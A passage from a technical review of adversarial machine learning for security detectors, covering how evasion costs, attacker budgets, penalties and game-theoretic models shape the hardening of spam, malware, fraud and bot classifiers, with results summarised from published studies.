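The simplest defence is to merge each class into one feature. If the example filter gives 3 points for "money or cash", swapping one word for the other doesn't change the score, and the minimal evasion cost returns to 4. On the Enron data, merged features often led to fewer errors than Brückner and Scheffer's filters. They did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam, where even an ordinary classifier had a fairly low error rate. Merging also prevents the detector from using differences between the words, such as a tendency for genuine senders to write "funds".

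Li and Vorobeychik also computed the defender's best linear filter in a Stackelberg game, using the attacker's best response under a chosen cost formula. This filter had clearly lower error than the alternatives on Enron, Ling-Spam and a collection of web advertisements. It used more features when the attacker could send more test messages. Computing time limits the method to dozens of features, according to the 2018 paper, whereas repeatedly retraining a detector on simulated attacks works with thousands.

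### When one action changes many features

An attacker changes features by editing an email or a program, so it is often more accurate to assign costs to the edits than to the features. Suppose that pasting a block of harmless code into a program costs 3 and changes ten features. If a defender assigns a cost of 1 to each feature, the estimated cost of changing all ten is 10, which is too high. The estimated cost of changing just one is 1, which is too low if pasting the block is the only way to change it, because the attacker would incur the full cost of 3 and have to accept the nine other changes.

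A more general cost function starts from a list of possible actions and their costs. The cost c(x, x′) is that of the least costly combination of actions that turns x into x′. The usual additive cost is the special case in which every action changes one feature. A substitute is a low-cost action that changes two. Research on malware attacks already uses actions of this kind. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of evading and hardening malware detectors, describes attacks that change real code in ways that have known effects on the features.

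The effects of an edit aren't always predictable. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the unintended changes side-effect features. An attacker who wants to change a program's features from x to x + δ may end up with x + δ + η, where η comes from whatever else the new code needs to fit in, such as parameters and imported components. These side effects can raise or lower the detector's score, and the same piece of code can have different side effects in different programs. A fixed list of effects for each action can therefore be wrong, so a defender who assigns costs to actions may have to carry out the edit and extract the features again.

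Links between features also make costs depend on direction. A PDF file consists of objects that refer to one another, and some detectors use the path to each object as a yes/no feature. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, record which paths disappear when they delete an object. Consider these four:

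- /Names
- /Names/JavaScript
- /Names/JavaScript/Names
- /Names/JavaScript/Names/JS

Deleting the object at the top removes all four features, while deleting the one at the bottom removes only the last. With an additive cost of 1 per feature, these edits cost 4 and 1, although each starts with a single deletion. Adding the last feature to a file that has none of the four requires adding the other three, so that edit can't cost 1.

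Adding code to malware is usually easier than removing code, because extra code needn't affect what the program does, while removal may stop it from working. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes that an attacker can pad a file with useless material to alter almost any static feature, meaning one that a detector measures without running the program. A cost formula for a detector that uses static features should therefore assign low costs to additions and high costs to removals.

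This asymmetry suggests using a monotonic detector as a defence. Its score never becomes more benign when features are added, so padding doesn't help the attacker. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* proves that monotonic models can yield robust detectors, and that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic one applied to some set of derived features. The earlier spam filter became monotonic when it stopped treating office text as a sign that an email was benign, but it then flagged a genuine office email. Real detectors can have the same problem. Pierazzi and colleagues report that an earlier monotonic detector for Windows malware had many false positives and an average 13% reduction in its detection rate. Monotonicity also doesn't stop substitution, because a spammer can lower the score by replacing "money" with the lower-scoring "cash".

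### Ruling out impossible changes

A defender can represent an impossible change to a single feature by setting its cost to infinity, but this doesn't work when the restriction concerns a combination of features. Suppose a phishing page must contain either a password form or a link to one. An infinite cost for removing the form rules out a working page that uses the link instead. Finite costs for removing the form and the link allow a page with neither, which can't steal passwords.

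A feasible set handles such cases. Let R(x) contain every feature vector that the attacker can produce by altering x while keeping the attack working. The attacker then looks for the lowest-cost x′ in R(x) that passes the detector. Setting c(x, x′) to infinity for every x′ outside R(x) gives the same result, as long as the infinite cost applies to the whole feature vector.

The attacker model has to exclude impossible changes during the search. In the general model that Li and Vorobeychik set out in 2018, the attacker finds the best change, checks it against a set of permitted ones, and goes back to the ideal instance if it isn't there. This works when the set represents a limit on cost, because if the lowest-cost successful change is over the limit, all the others are too. But it can give the wrong answer when the set is used to rule out impossible changes. Suppose the lowest-cost successful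 change costs 2 but is impossible, the next costs 3 and is possible, and the gain is 8. A real attacker would make the second change, but this procedure predicts no evasion. Impossible changes should be excluded by the model's other constraint, which applies during the search.

Finding R(x) is difficult because detectors discard information when they extract features. Many different files can have the same feature vector, and some feature vectors don't match any file. An object added to a PDF makes the file larger, for example, so with no other edits there is no file that has the extra object and a smaller size. Pierazzi and colleagues list four things to specify:

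- the edits the attacker can make, such as adding code but not removing it;
- the behaviour that the edited file must keep, and the tests that check it;
- how convincing the file must look to a human analyst;
- the automatic processing it must survive, such as the removal of unused code.

They also prove that a working attack exists only if some change in feature space succeeds under the corresponding constraints. The converse holds if the attacker can produce every feature vector that the constraints permit. A defender can use the first result as a screening test. If the attacker's costs are specified correctly and evasion is unprofitable even with some constraints left out, it is also unprofitable for a real attacker, who has fewer options.

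The costs assigned to feature changes may be wrong, however, as Pierazzi and colleagues found with about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018. They attacked DREBIN, a linear detector with yes/no features such as permissions and web addresses, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Their attack added working code from benign apps to malicious ones, and it evaded both detectors with every app that the software could modify. Evading Sec-SVM required adding more features, but the apps that evaded the two detectors had similar overall statistics, and inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds. The number of changed features therefore overstated the extra protection that Sec-SVM provided. The success rate leaves out apps on which the code-analysis tool failed, and the attacker had full knowledge of the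 detector. These conditions were the same for both detectors, so they are unlikely to explain why the extra features required so little extra effort.

If a model based on feature changes omits constraints, it underestimates the minimal evasion cost, because its attacker can choose changes that no real file could contain. It can also overestimate that cost by assigning separate costs to features that change together.

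### Testing hardened detectors on working PDF files

Tong and colleagues tested whether a detector trained against simplified feature changes can resist attacks that use working files. Their simulated attacker minimizes the detector's score plus a constant times the squared L2 distance from the original. For yes/no features, that distance is the number of features changed. They hardened each detector by repeatedly generating evasions, adding them to the training data as malicious examples, and retraining.

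They then attacked the hardened detectors with EvadeML, a program that inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a malicious PDF and runs the result in an isolated environment to check that it still behaves maliciously. For comparison, they hardened other detectors by training them on EvadeML's output. The table shows the percentage of 100 malicious test files that EvadeML failed to get past each detector.

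| Detector and its features | Not hardened | Trained on feature changes | Trained on feature changes, conserved features fixed | Trained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013: 6,087 structural paths | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost: 961 merged paths | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate-R: 135 numeric features of content and metadata | 2% | 100% | – | 96% |
| PDFRate-B: the same 135 as yes/no features | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not needed |

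Training on unrestricted feature changes worked for the detectors that examine a file's content, but left the two that examine its structure open to many attacks. Whether a simple distance is good enough therefore depends on the features. Tong and colleagues identified conserved features, which an attacker can't change in isolation without disabling the attack. They deleted each object from a malicious file and checked whether the malicious behaviour stopped. If it did, they replaced the object with one from a benign file and checked again. They combined the results from many files and dropped a feature if the files that could do without it outnumbered those that needed it by at least three to one. This left 8 conserved features for SL2013, 7 for Hidost and 4 for PDFRate-B.

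Forbidding the simulated attacker to change these few features raised SL2013's robustness from 62% to 87% and Hidost's from 70% to 100%. In effect, Tong and colleagues assigned an infinite cost to changing each conserved feature. Training against this weaker attacker produced a stronger detector, probably because the unrestricted attacker generates "malicious" examples that cannot carry out an attack, and learning to flag them reduces a detector's reliance on the features that real attacks need. The restriction also improved accuracy on ordinary files, especially at low false positive rates.

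The conserved features can be hard to find by other means. A standard statistical method for selecting 8 of SL2013's features picked only 3 of the conserved ones, because a feature can be essential to an attack and still be common in benign files. When Tong and colleagues fixed only the conserved features that involve JavaScript, as an expert might, SL2013's robustness rose to 100%, but Hidost's was only 53%, compared with 70% when no features were fixed. A partial list of impossible changes can therefore leave a classifier less robust than having no list.

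Training on EvadeML's output wasn't a dependable alternative either, despite the high figures in the table. Against MalGAN, an attack that only adds features, most detectors trained on EvadeML had a robustness of 0%, while those trained with conserved features stayed at 100%. Tong and colleagues generated the MalGAN attacks as feature vectors and didn't build the files, because they thought adding the corresponding objects to a PDF would be straightforward. They also designed an attack that hides the conserved features by exploiting a fault in how PDFRate extracts features. A detector that used only the conserved features caught none of these files, while one that used all the features and had been retrained with the conserved ones fixed caught 98%.

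Measuring cost from a malicious ideal instance can overstate the cost of another attack, reverse mimicry, in which the attacker inserts malicious code into a benign file. The resulting file may be very far from any existing malicious file but take little work to make. Structural detectors that used only the conserved features missed a non-trivial share of these files, because the inserted code used paths that those detectors didn't measure. A defender who expects this attack should measure the cost from the benign file and include the work of inserting the malicious code.

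### Later tests on PDF and Windows malware

In a newer test, a detector trained with conserved features produced more false positives than the original results suggest. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) rebuilt this structural detector in *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*. It caught just over half of the reverse mimicry files, and it flagged 4.96% of benign files in the standard collection and 12.59% in a more varied one. Tong and colleagues had mostly reported how well their detectors ranked malicious files above benign ones across all thresholds. A detector can score very well on that measure and still flag too many benign files at the threshold its operator uses.

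Liu and colleagues propose a detector that analyses the content of each object together with the references between objects. It caught all the reverse mimicry files and flagged 0.07% of benign files in the standard collection. The improvement depended heavily on the data used to prepare the detector's language model, and the same design caught only 42% when they used a smaller set of files. On the more varied collection, the better version still flagged almost 5% of benign files, so part of the false positive problem comes from the change in data.

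The mismatch between feature changes and working files also appears in Windows malware. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, studied a detector that converts each program into an image and retrains every month. Their pixel attack slightly altered all the pixels of the image, within an L∞ limit, whether or not any program could produce the result. Their program attack rearranged the program while preserving its behavior. Against the unhardened detector, the pixel attack always succeeded and the program attack succeeded 13% of the time.

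Training on altered images cut the pixel attack's success rate to as little as 3.2%, but gave no consistent protection against altered programs. Training on altered programs cut the program attack's success rate to about 5%, but the pixel attack still succeeded every time. This may matter little in practice, since the altered images may not correspond to any working program.

The gap between 100% and 13% has causes besides the need for a working program. The pixel attacker had full access to the detector, whereas the program attacker saw only its scores. The program attack also succeeded more than 90% of the time against a different detector, so the 13% is weak evidence about Windows detectors in general. Li and colleagues put no restriction comparable to conserved features on the pixel attack. Their results therefore agree with the PDF findings on unrestricted feature changes, but they didn't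 test whether ruling out impossible changes would help on Windows.

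## Setting the attacker's gain, budget and penalties

The cost function and the list of impossible changes determine the minimal evasion cost, m. Whether the attacker will accept this cost depends on what it gains by evading the classifier, its budget and what it loses if the defender catches it. Models limit the attacker's costs in four main ways.

| Limit | The attacker evades if | What the defender must estimate |
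|---|---|---|
| Cost budget | m ≤ ε | One budget, ε |
| Gain minus cost | g(x) − m ≥ τ | The gain g(x) from each input and the profit τ that the attacker requires |
| Shrinking gain | g(x)e^(−δd) ≥ τ | The gain, the required return τ and the rate δ at which changes reduce the gain |
| Query budget | It finds an affordable change within n tests | The number of tests and the cost of each |

In the third row, d is the smallest distance the attacker must move from the ideal instance to pass the detector.

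### A fixed budget or a required profit

Suppose a card fraudster can get past a detector by making a change that costs $250. For a $200 transaction, the change would lose $50, so it isn't worth making. For a $2,000 transaction, it leaves a profit of $1,750. No single cost budget reproduces both decisions. With a budget of $300, the modeled fraudster would spend $250 to steal $200, and with a budget of $200, they would pass up the $1,750 profit.

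Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, call an attacker with a fixed budget cost-bounded and one that requires a certain profit utility-bounded. The utility-bounded attacker accepts a change if g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ. If the change leaves the gain as it was, so that g(x′) = g(x), this condition becomes

c(x, x′) ≤ ε(x) = g(x) − τ.

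The attacker then behaves as if it had a separate budget for each input. With τ = 0, the fraudster's budgets are $200 and $2,000. If it requires a net gain of at least $100, they are $100 and $1,900. A single budget gives the same predictions as gain minus cost only if every malicious input has the same gain. That may be roughly true of spam batches that advertise one product, but it is not true of card payments or loans.

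Both attackers accept any change within their limit, whereas an attacker that maximizes its profit makes the cheapest one. The same inputs get through either way, but their altered versions can differ, which matters to a defender who trains on predicted attacks. Kireev and colleagues also tried an attacker that maximizes profit within a fixed budget, and in preliminary experiments its results were almost the same as the cost-bounded attacker's.

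A fixed budget is more realistic for an attacker short of cash, but it usually covers all the attacks together. Suppose the fraudster has $500 and three transactions, worth $2,000, $900 and $600, each of which needs the $250 change. All three would be profitable, but the fraudster can afford only two, so it skips the smallest and forgoes $350. The defender can represent this shortage by raising the required profit, τ, to $400. The prediction is the same, because the smallest transaction's $350 profit falls below τ while the other two bring in $1,750 and $650.

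### A gain that shrinks with each change

A model can represent an attack's lost effectiveness by multiplying the gain by a factor that falls with distance from the ideal instance, such as e^(−δd). The attacker still prefers the passing input closest to the ideal instance, but the distance it will tolerate depends on the gain in a different way. Rearranging the condition in the table gives

d ≤ ln(g(x)/τ)/δ,

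so the tolerated distance grows only with the logarithm of the gain.

Suppose each edit removes 10% of a batch's remaining value, and sending the batch costs $1 regardless of how much the spammer has edited it. A batch initially worth $8 is still worth sending after 19 edits, and one initially worth $80 after 41. If each edit instead cost a fixed $0.80 (10% of $8), the $8 batch would be worth sending after at most 8 edits and the $80 batch after at most 98. A defender who estimates a fixed cost per edit when batches are worth little will therefore expect far too much editing when they become more valuable.

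The shrinking gain never reaches zero, so it can't by itself deter an attacker. Without the $1 sending cost or some other minimum return, the spammer in this model would make any number of edits.

### Query budgets

If the attacker doesn't know the detector, a limit on the number of test messages can raise the cost of evasion. In the earlier spam-filter example, the cheapest successful edit costs $5 and a delivered batch is worth $8. A spammer who reaches the limit before finding that edit may know only that dropping both the product name and the link works. Doing so costs $10, which is more than the batch is worth, so the spammer gives up.

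Such limits have to be tight to provide much protection. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, prove that if a defender can efficiently learn a detector of some type from examples, an attacker can efficiently learn a close copy of it from its decisions. "Efficiently" means that the number of examples and the computing time grow only polynomially as the required accuracy rises. The attacker's task is easier in one respect, because some detector of that type fits the detector's own decisions perfectly, while even the best one may make mistakes on real email. In their tests on the Enron emails, an attacker could copy both a naive Bayes filter and a support vector machine. The attacker copied the support vector machine more accurately because that learning method works better for both sides.

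They also considered a defender who switches at random between two detectors. If the detectors disagree on a share Δ of inputs and the defender uses one of them with probability p, the attacker's best copy is wrong on a share Δ × min(p, 1 − p) of inputs. For example, if the detectors disagree on 10% of inputs and the defender uses each half the time, the best copy is wrong on 5% of inputs.

Randomizing equally between two detectors does little to stop a targeted attack, in which the attacker picks one input that a particular detector misses. The attack works whenever the defender uses that detector and usually works against the other one too, so it succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2, where Δ is the fraction of inputs on which the detectors disagree. Two detectors that are each wrong on 5% of inputs disagree on at most 10%, so the attack succeeds at least 95% of the time. Equal randomization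 is still the defender's best policy against targeted attacks. Against indiscriminate attacks, such as ordinary spam, the defender usually does best to always use the more accurate detector.

Vorobeychik and Li's attacker pays nothing for its tests, so their results cover what it can learn but not whether learning it is worth the cost. In practice, each test may use up an email account or a stolen card. Suppose copying a filter takes 500 messages at $2 each. If evasion brings in $3 per batch, as in the earlier example, the spammer must send 334 batches to come out ahead. A defender who replaces the filter before the 334th batch makes the testing unprofitable, even though the spammer could afford every edit.

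### Training against budgets and against profits

Kireev and colleagues tested whether the choice between a fixed budget and a required profit affects how well a hardened detector works. They used three datasets like those used in fraud and abuse detection, and based the costs on hypothetical scenarios and some black-market prices.

| Dataset | Size | What the attacker can change | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
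| TwitterBot | More than 3,400 accounts | Account activity, such as likes and retweets | Number of followers |
| IEEE-CIS | About 600,000 payments | Device type ($0.10), email domain ($0.20), card type ($20) | Amount of the payment |
| Home Credit | About 300,000 loan applicants | 28 of 33 features, including income, documents and credit scores | Amount of the loan |

Most of the loan features cost between $0.10 and $1,000 to change. For credit scores, Kireev and colleagues modelled a practice in which an applicant pays to share the credit record of someone with a perfect score. Each purchase costs $10,000 and halves the gap between the applicant's score and the maximum of 1, so moving from 0.5 to 0.75 costs the same as moving from 0.9 to 0.95.

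The simulated attacker changes one feature at a time, choosing the change that moves the detector's score furthest per dollar. On the payment data, the median attack cost the minimum possible. The average attack cost 1.8 times the minimum, because a few cost over 100 times the minimum. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against ordinary detectors, averaged over a logistic regression, a set of decision trees and TabNet, a neural network designed for tabular data.

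| Dataset | Smaller fixed budget | Larger fixed budget | Budget equal to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 45.3% ($10) | 56.6% ($30) | 56.2% |
| TwitterBot | 80.2% ($1,000) | 85.4% ($10,000) | 21.6% |

For payments, a $30 budget and a budget equal to the gain lead to nearly the same success rate, probably because changing all three features costs only $20.30, less than most payments are worth. The choice of budget matters much more for Twitter accounts. An attacker with $1,000 to spend on each account can disguise four out of five, but only about one in five is worth disguising. The one-in-five figure depends on the questionable assumption that each follower is worth a dollar to the attacker.

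Against the undefended TabNet detector, the cost-bounded attacker could disguise nearly all the payments in the test data, for an average profit of $125. Average profits across detectors ranged from about $10 to $125 for payments and from $400,000 to $600,000 for loans.

Kireev and colleagues hardened their detectors by adversarial training, that is, by training them on simulated attacks. Their own attack was too slow for this because each altered input can take thousands of calls to the detector. They replaced it with an approximation:

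- Each category becomes a set of numbers between 0 and 1, so the simulated attacker can switch a payment partly from one card type to another.
- Every switch within a categorical feature costs as much as the cheapest one.
- Numeric features have separate costs per unit for increases and decreases.
- The attacker repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most increases the detector's error, and then returns to the nearest point within its budget.

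The approximate cost is never higher than the assumed one, so the detector trains against an attacker with at least as many options as the assumed attacker. Training against a utility-bounded attacker uses the same procedure, but sets the budget for each input to g(x) − τ, or zero if that is negative. The detector therefore learns to resist high-cost changes to inputs that offer the attacker a large gain, and ignores changes that cost more than the input's budget.

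The simplest alternative to adversarial training is to drop every feature the attacker can change. On TwitterBot, this lowered accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%, which left little for adversarial training to improve. Accuracy fell further on the payments data, from 75.5% to 68.5%, and on the loans data, from 68.0% to 55.6%, so Kireev and colleagues tested their adversarial training on those two datasets.

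Each kind of training worked against the attacker it assumed, with some exceptions on the loan data. A detector trained with a fixed budget let attackers profit only if they spent more than that budget. Attackers with $1,000 could profit heavily if the defender had assumed $10. On payments, a detector trained against a utility-bounded attacker stopped every attacker who wanted more profit than the assumed target, τ. On loans, some attackers with higher profit targets still got through when the assumed τ was below $500,000. Training with a τ of $1 million cut the attack success rate by 40% without reducing accuracy.

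The two kinds of training differed more when the defender had assumed the wrong attacker. Training against profit-seeking attackers also improved resistance to attackers with fixed budgets on both datasets, but training against fixed budgets worked less reliably against profit-seeking attackers. On payments it reduced their success, though at a budget of $30 it lowered accuracy so much that dropping the changeable features was the better choice. On loans it made little difference, and with a budget of $4,000 the attacker's profit was higher than against the untrained detector. A defence that treats all attacks as equally valuable can therefore be worse than no defence. A likely reason is that an attacker seeking a loan of several hundred thousand dollars will spend far more than $4,000, so the training lowers accuracy without covering the attacks that matter most.

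At any level of accuracy, training on gains consistently left profit-seeking attackers with less profit than training on a fixed budget did. Neither method had a clear advantage against attackers with fixed budgets. Kireev and colleagues therefore recommend training on gains when the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants. But the defender must then estimate the value of every input. Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that their defences depend on good estimates of costs, budgets and gains, but argue that a lower bound on the attacker's costs is enough. Whether it is enough depends on how the detector responds to errors in those costs.

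All these results assume that the attacker can't change its gain. In another test on payments, Kireev and colleagues let the attacker raise the payment amount at a cost of $1 for each extra dollar. The cost and the extra gain cancel out, so the attacker can use the amount to mislead the detector without losing profit. The formula g(x) − τ counts the increase as spending but leaves out the matching rise in gain. Training on gains still helped, but detectors trained with a low τ were no longer reliably stronger than those trained with a high one.

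### Penalties for being caught

An attacker may lose more than its effort when a detector flags an input. A bank may close the account, or an app store may ban the developer. Let q be the chance that the detector flags the altered input and F the penalty if it does. If the attacker pays the cost c whatever happens, its expected utility is

(1 − q)G − qF − c.

Without a penalty, evasion is worthwhile for a spammer with a gain of $8 and a cost of $5 if the probability of detection, q, is below 37.5%. A penalty of $4 lowers that limit to 25%. Kireev and colleagues suggest including the penalty in the gain by subtracting the expected loss from detection, which leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

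A penalty also gives the attacker a reason to send nothing when evasion isn't worthwhile, because sending an ideal instance that the filter will block now lowers the attacker's payoff. The detector then catches fewer attacks because it deters more of them, and a defender who counts only blocked attacks may think that the detector has become worse.

False alarms, by contrast, cost only the defender. Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, give the standard rule for a detector that estimates the probability that an input is malicious. It should flag the input when that probability exceeds

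cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative).

If blocking a genuine email is ten times as bad as missing spam, a filter should block an email only when the probability that it is spam exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. Choosing a threshold is harder when attackers adapt. Lisý, Kessl and Pevný's *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* gives the example of an attacker who guesses passwords and must choose how many to try per second. If the defender inspects only very high rates, the attacker can guess quickly, but inspecting lower rates too means investigating many users who have forgotten their passwords.

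### A game with rewards, penalties and false alarms

Dritsoula and colleagues analyse a game that includes all these payoffs. The attacker chooses an attack v and receives a reward R(v) whether or not the detector flags the attack, but incurs a penalty F if it is flagged. This suits attacks that do damage before the defender reacts, such as a malicious app that earns money until the store removes it. In that case, the penalty is the future income that the attacker loses. Honest users behave at random, following a distribution that both sides know.

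The defender's payoff is the negative of the attacker's, minus the losses from false alarms. The defender therefore loses R(v) to each attack and gains F from each detection. If a share p of users are attackers, there are (1 − p)/p honest users for every attacker, and the defender loses a fixed amount for each honest user it flags.

In an example app store, one developer in five is malicious. All amounts are in thousands of dollars. A malicious app can fake a few ad clicks and earn 2, or fake many and earn 8. A ban costs its developer 10. Flagging an honest app costs the store 5, and 10% of honest apps have click patterns that look like heavy faking. With four honest apps for every malicious one, flagging every app with such patterns costs the store 4 × 10% × 5 = 2 in false alarms per malicious app.

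Neither side can follow a predictable plan. If the store always flags heavy clicking, attackers fake only a few clicks, and the policy catches nobody but honest developers. If the store therefore stops flagging, attackers return to heavy faking, which makes flagging worthwhile again. In equilibrium each side randomizes so that the other has nothing to gain by switching:

- The attacker is indifferent if 8 − 10q = 2, so the store flags heavy-clicking apps with probability q = 60%.
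- The store is indifferent if the expected benefit of catching an attacker equals the false-alarm cost of 2. Each catch is worth 10, so 20% of attackers fake heavily.

The store never flags light clicking. Doing so would catch the other 80% of attackers, for a benefit of 8, but the false alarms would lose the store 4 × 90% × 5 = 18. The attacker earns 2 on average and the store loses 3.2, of which 1.2 comes from false alarms.

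| Penalty | Cost of a false alarm | Heavy-clicking apps flagged | Attackers who fake heavily | Attacker's payoff | Store's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 60% | 20% | 2 | −3.2 |
| 15 | 5 | 40% | 13% | 2 | −2.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 3 | −5 |
| 10 | 10 | 60% | 40% | 2 | −4.4 |
| 10 | 30 | 0% | 100% | 8 | −8 |

A larger penalty lets the store flag fewer apps, because each flag is a stronger deterrent. If the penalty is only 5, heavy faking is worthwhile even when detection is certain, so every attacker does it and gets caught. Doubling the cost of a false alarm from 5 to 10 doubles the share of attackers who fake heavily, since the store needs more of them to justify its false alarms, but doesn't change how often the store flags. At a false-alarm cost of 30, flagging would lose more than it could recover, so the store stops flagging and the attacker's payoff jumps to 8. Dritsoula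 and colleagues also find in larger examples that the attacker's payoff stays level for a while and then jumps as the cost of a false alarm rises.

### Why the detector becomes a threshold on reward

If there are 100 possible attacks, the defender could flag any set of them, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ possible detectors. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender loses nothing by considering only 101 of these. Each one flags every input whose reward to an attacker would reach a certain threshold, including one detector whose threshold is so high that it flags nothing.

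The proof uses the fact that the payoffs depend only on how often the defender flags each input. In equilibrium, the defender must flag an input with a higher reward at least as often as one with a lower reward. Otherwise no attacker would use the less rewarding attack, and flagging it would produce only false alarms, so the defender would stop flagging it. The defender can draw a threshold at random to produce any set of flagging rates that rises with the reward.

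Except at the ends of the range, the defender chooses each threshold with a probability equal to the increase in reward from the next lower attack, divided by the penalty. For the app store this is (8 − 2)/10, or 60%. In one of Dritsoula and colleagues' examples, an attacker can hit a target up to 100 times, each hit is worth 1 and the penalty is 120, so each threshold within the range has a probability of 1/120. The attacker uses the more rewarding attacks in proportion to how often honest users produce the same inputs.

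A detector with a straight boundary, such as logistic regression, generally can't match these thresholds unless the reward function has the same shape. The defender therefore needs to know which attacks are worth more, as well as which features are more common in attacks. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) extends the approach to defenders who don't know the attacker's objective.

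The results depend on the attacker keeping its reward when caught. Dritsoula and colleagues note that this is wrong for spam, since a blocked message earns nothing. If the two attacks in the app example earned a reward only when they got through and carried no other penalty, the attacker would be indifferent between them when 8(1 − q) = 2, and the defender would have to flag the larger one 75% of the time instead of 60%. The results also depend on the penalty being the same for every attack, which is reasonable for a ban but not for a tax fine that rises with the amount hidden.

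### What a zero-sum model gets wrong

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. The app-store game isn't zero-sum, because the attacker gains nothing from the store's false alarms. But the false-alarm cost doesn't depend on what the attacker does, so adding it to the attacker's payoff wouldn't change the attacker's choices. Dritsoula and colleagues therefore add it, which gives a zero-sum game that has the same equilibrium strategies and can be solved with standard linear programming. The conversion also guarantees a limit on the defender's average loss, whatever the attacker does. The store keeps its average loss to 3.2 by flagging 60% of heavy-clicking apps.

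The conversion works because the model assumes that the store gains as much from a ban as the attacker loses. Suppose instead that the attacker loses 15 and the store still gains 10. A store that assumes the two are equal flags 60% of heavy-clicking apps and loses 3.2. If it announced its policy in advance, it could deter heavy faking by flagging just over 40%, for a loss of about 2.8. The zero-sum assumption therefore leads the store to flag about 50% more honest apps than necessary.

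The error is larger when the harm differs from the attacker's reward. Suppose heavy faking still earns the attacker 8 but does 80 in damage. A store that assumes the attacker earns 80 concludes that no ban can deter the attacker, flags every heavy-clicking app and expects to lose 72 per attacker. In fact the attacker switches to light faking and the store loses 4. Flagging just over 60% of heavy-clicking apps would also have made the attacker switch, and the store would have lost only 3.2.

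This last policy works only if the store commits to it first. If both sides move at the same time, the equilibrium stays at 60% flagging and 20% heavy faking no matter how much damage the attack does, because a flag comes too late to undo the damage. The store then loses 17.6 per attacker. A defender whose losses exceed the attacker's gains therefore has a strong reason to commit to a policy that attackers can observe.

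An attacker that wants to maximize the defender's losses may not choose the attack that causes the most errors. Hartnett and colleagues, who model the contest as zero-sum, tested this on image classifiers. They assigned largely arbitrary costs to errors, with a very high cost for mistaking one of 100 "sensitive" classes for one of 900 others. An attack that pushed images towards costly wrong labels cut accuracy from 68.3% to 56.9% and raised the average cost of errors from 6.47 to 8.45. Another attack, which directly targeted the classifier's expected cost, left accuracy higher, at 60.1%, but raised the average cost to 13.94. A defender who measured only accuracy would have underestimated the second attack.

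## Putting numbers on the costs

The examples so far have mostly used invented prices, such as $4 for dropping a product name. A defender with a real detector has to find these numbers. The table lists methods for doing so, from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Method | What it can identify | What it can't identify |
|---|---|---|
| Expert ranking | Which changes are harder, and in which direction | How much harder, or whether the gain covers the cost |
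| Operator time | The labour each change takes | Lost effectiveness, or the skill of real attackers |
| Market prices | What a buyer pays for an input on a given date | Lost effectiveness, or the costs of attackers who make their own |
| Observed changes | Limits on the costs of attackers who stay active | The costs of those who give up |
| Paid experiments | How far people change a feature for a known reward | The costs of people unlike the participants |

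This order assumes that the people studied resemble the attacker. A current price from a market that attackers use may be a better guide than a careful experiment on people who have never attacked anything. Most defenders will need to combine methods, for example using prices for accounts, timings for text edits and judgement for lost sales.

### Expert ranking

Security analysts can often tell which features are hard to change without knowing what the change would cost. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, use such judgements to train detectors made of many decision trees. They suggest that the expert consider five factors:

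- money, since a new domain costs less than a new server;
- functionality, since a website that mines cryptocurrency must keep the code that does the mining;
- suspicion, since an account that tweets more than 99% of users attracts attention;
- direction, since adding unneeded libraries to malware is easier than removing useful ones;
- the starting point, since some attackers alter a benign input instead of a malicious one.

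The expert then rates the cost of raising and of lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. Chen and colleagues did this for 25 features of links posted on Twitter, most of which describe the chain of redirects between a tweet and its landing page. Lengthening the chain has a negligible cost, while shortening it has a low cost because it makes the operation less flexible. Only three changes have a high cost. Reducing the geographical distance the chain covers is difficult because spammers often can't choose where their machines are, and the other two changes would require more "bulletproof" servers to host the malicious pages.

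Ranking features by cost doesn't establish how much more one costs to change than another, so Chen and colleagues had to choose the ratios. In one version, changing a feature by a given share of its range costs twice as much for a low-cost feature as for a negligible-cost one, and four times as much for a medium-cost one. The attacker can't change high-cost features at all. They trained 19 detectors with different limits on how far the attacker could move each feature, then computed the lowest-cost evasion for an attacker who knew the detector. The table compares two of these detectors with an ordinary one and with two trained by an older method that used the same limit for every feature.

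| Training | Accuracy | False positive rate | Average evasion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 |
| Same limit for all features (3% of range) | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.080 |
| Same limit for all features (10% of range) | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.156 |
| Ranked costs, four levels | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 |
| Ranked costs, medium and high merged | 97.82% | 2.65% | 0.104 |

Chen and colleagues' main result is a 10.6-fold increase in the cost of evasion, from 0.010 to 0.106. These costs are weighted shares of each feature's range, not money. A cost of 0.010 equals moving one negligible-cost feature by 1% of its range, and 0.106 equals moving it by 10.6%. How hard that is for a spammer depends on the feature and on the largest value in the data, which sets the range.

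The ranking's clearest benefit is fewer false positives. The detector with a uniform 10% limit was the most expensive to evade, but it flagged 12% of benign links. The detector that merged medium and high costs was more expensive to evade than the one with a uniform 3% limit, and its false positive rate was less than half as high. It still flagged three times as many benign links as the ordinary detector.

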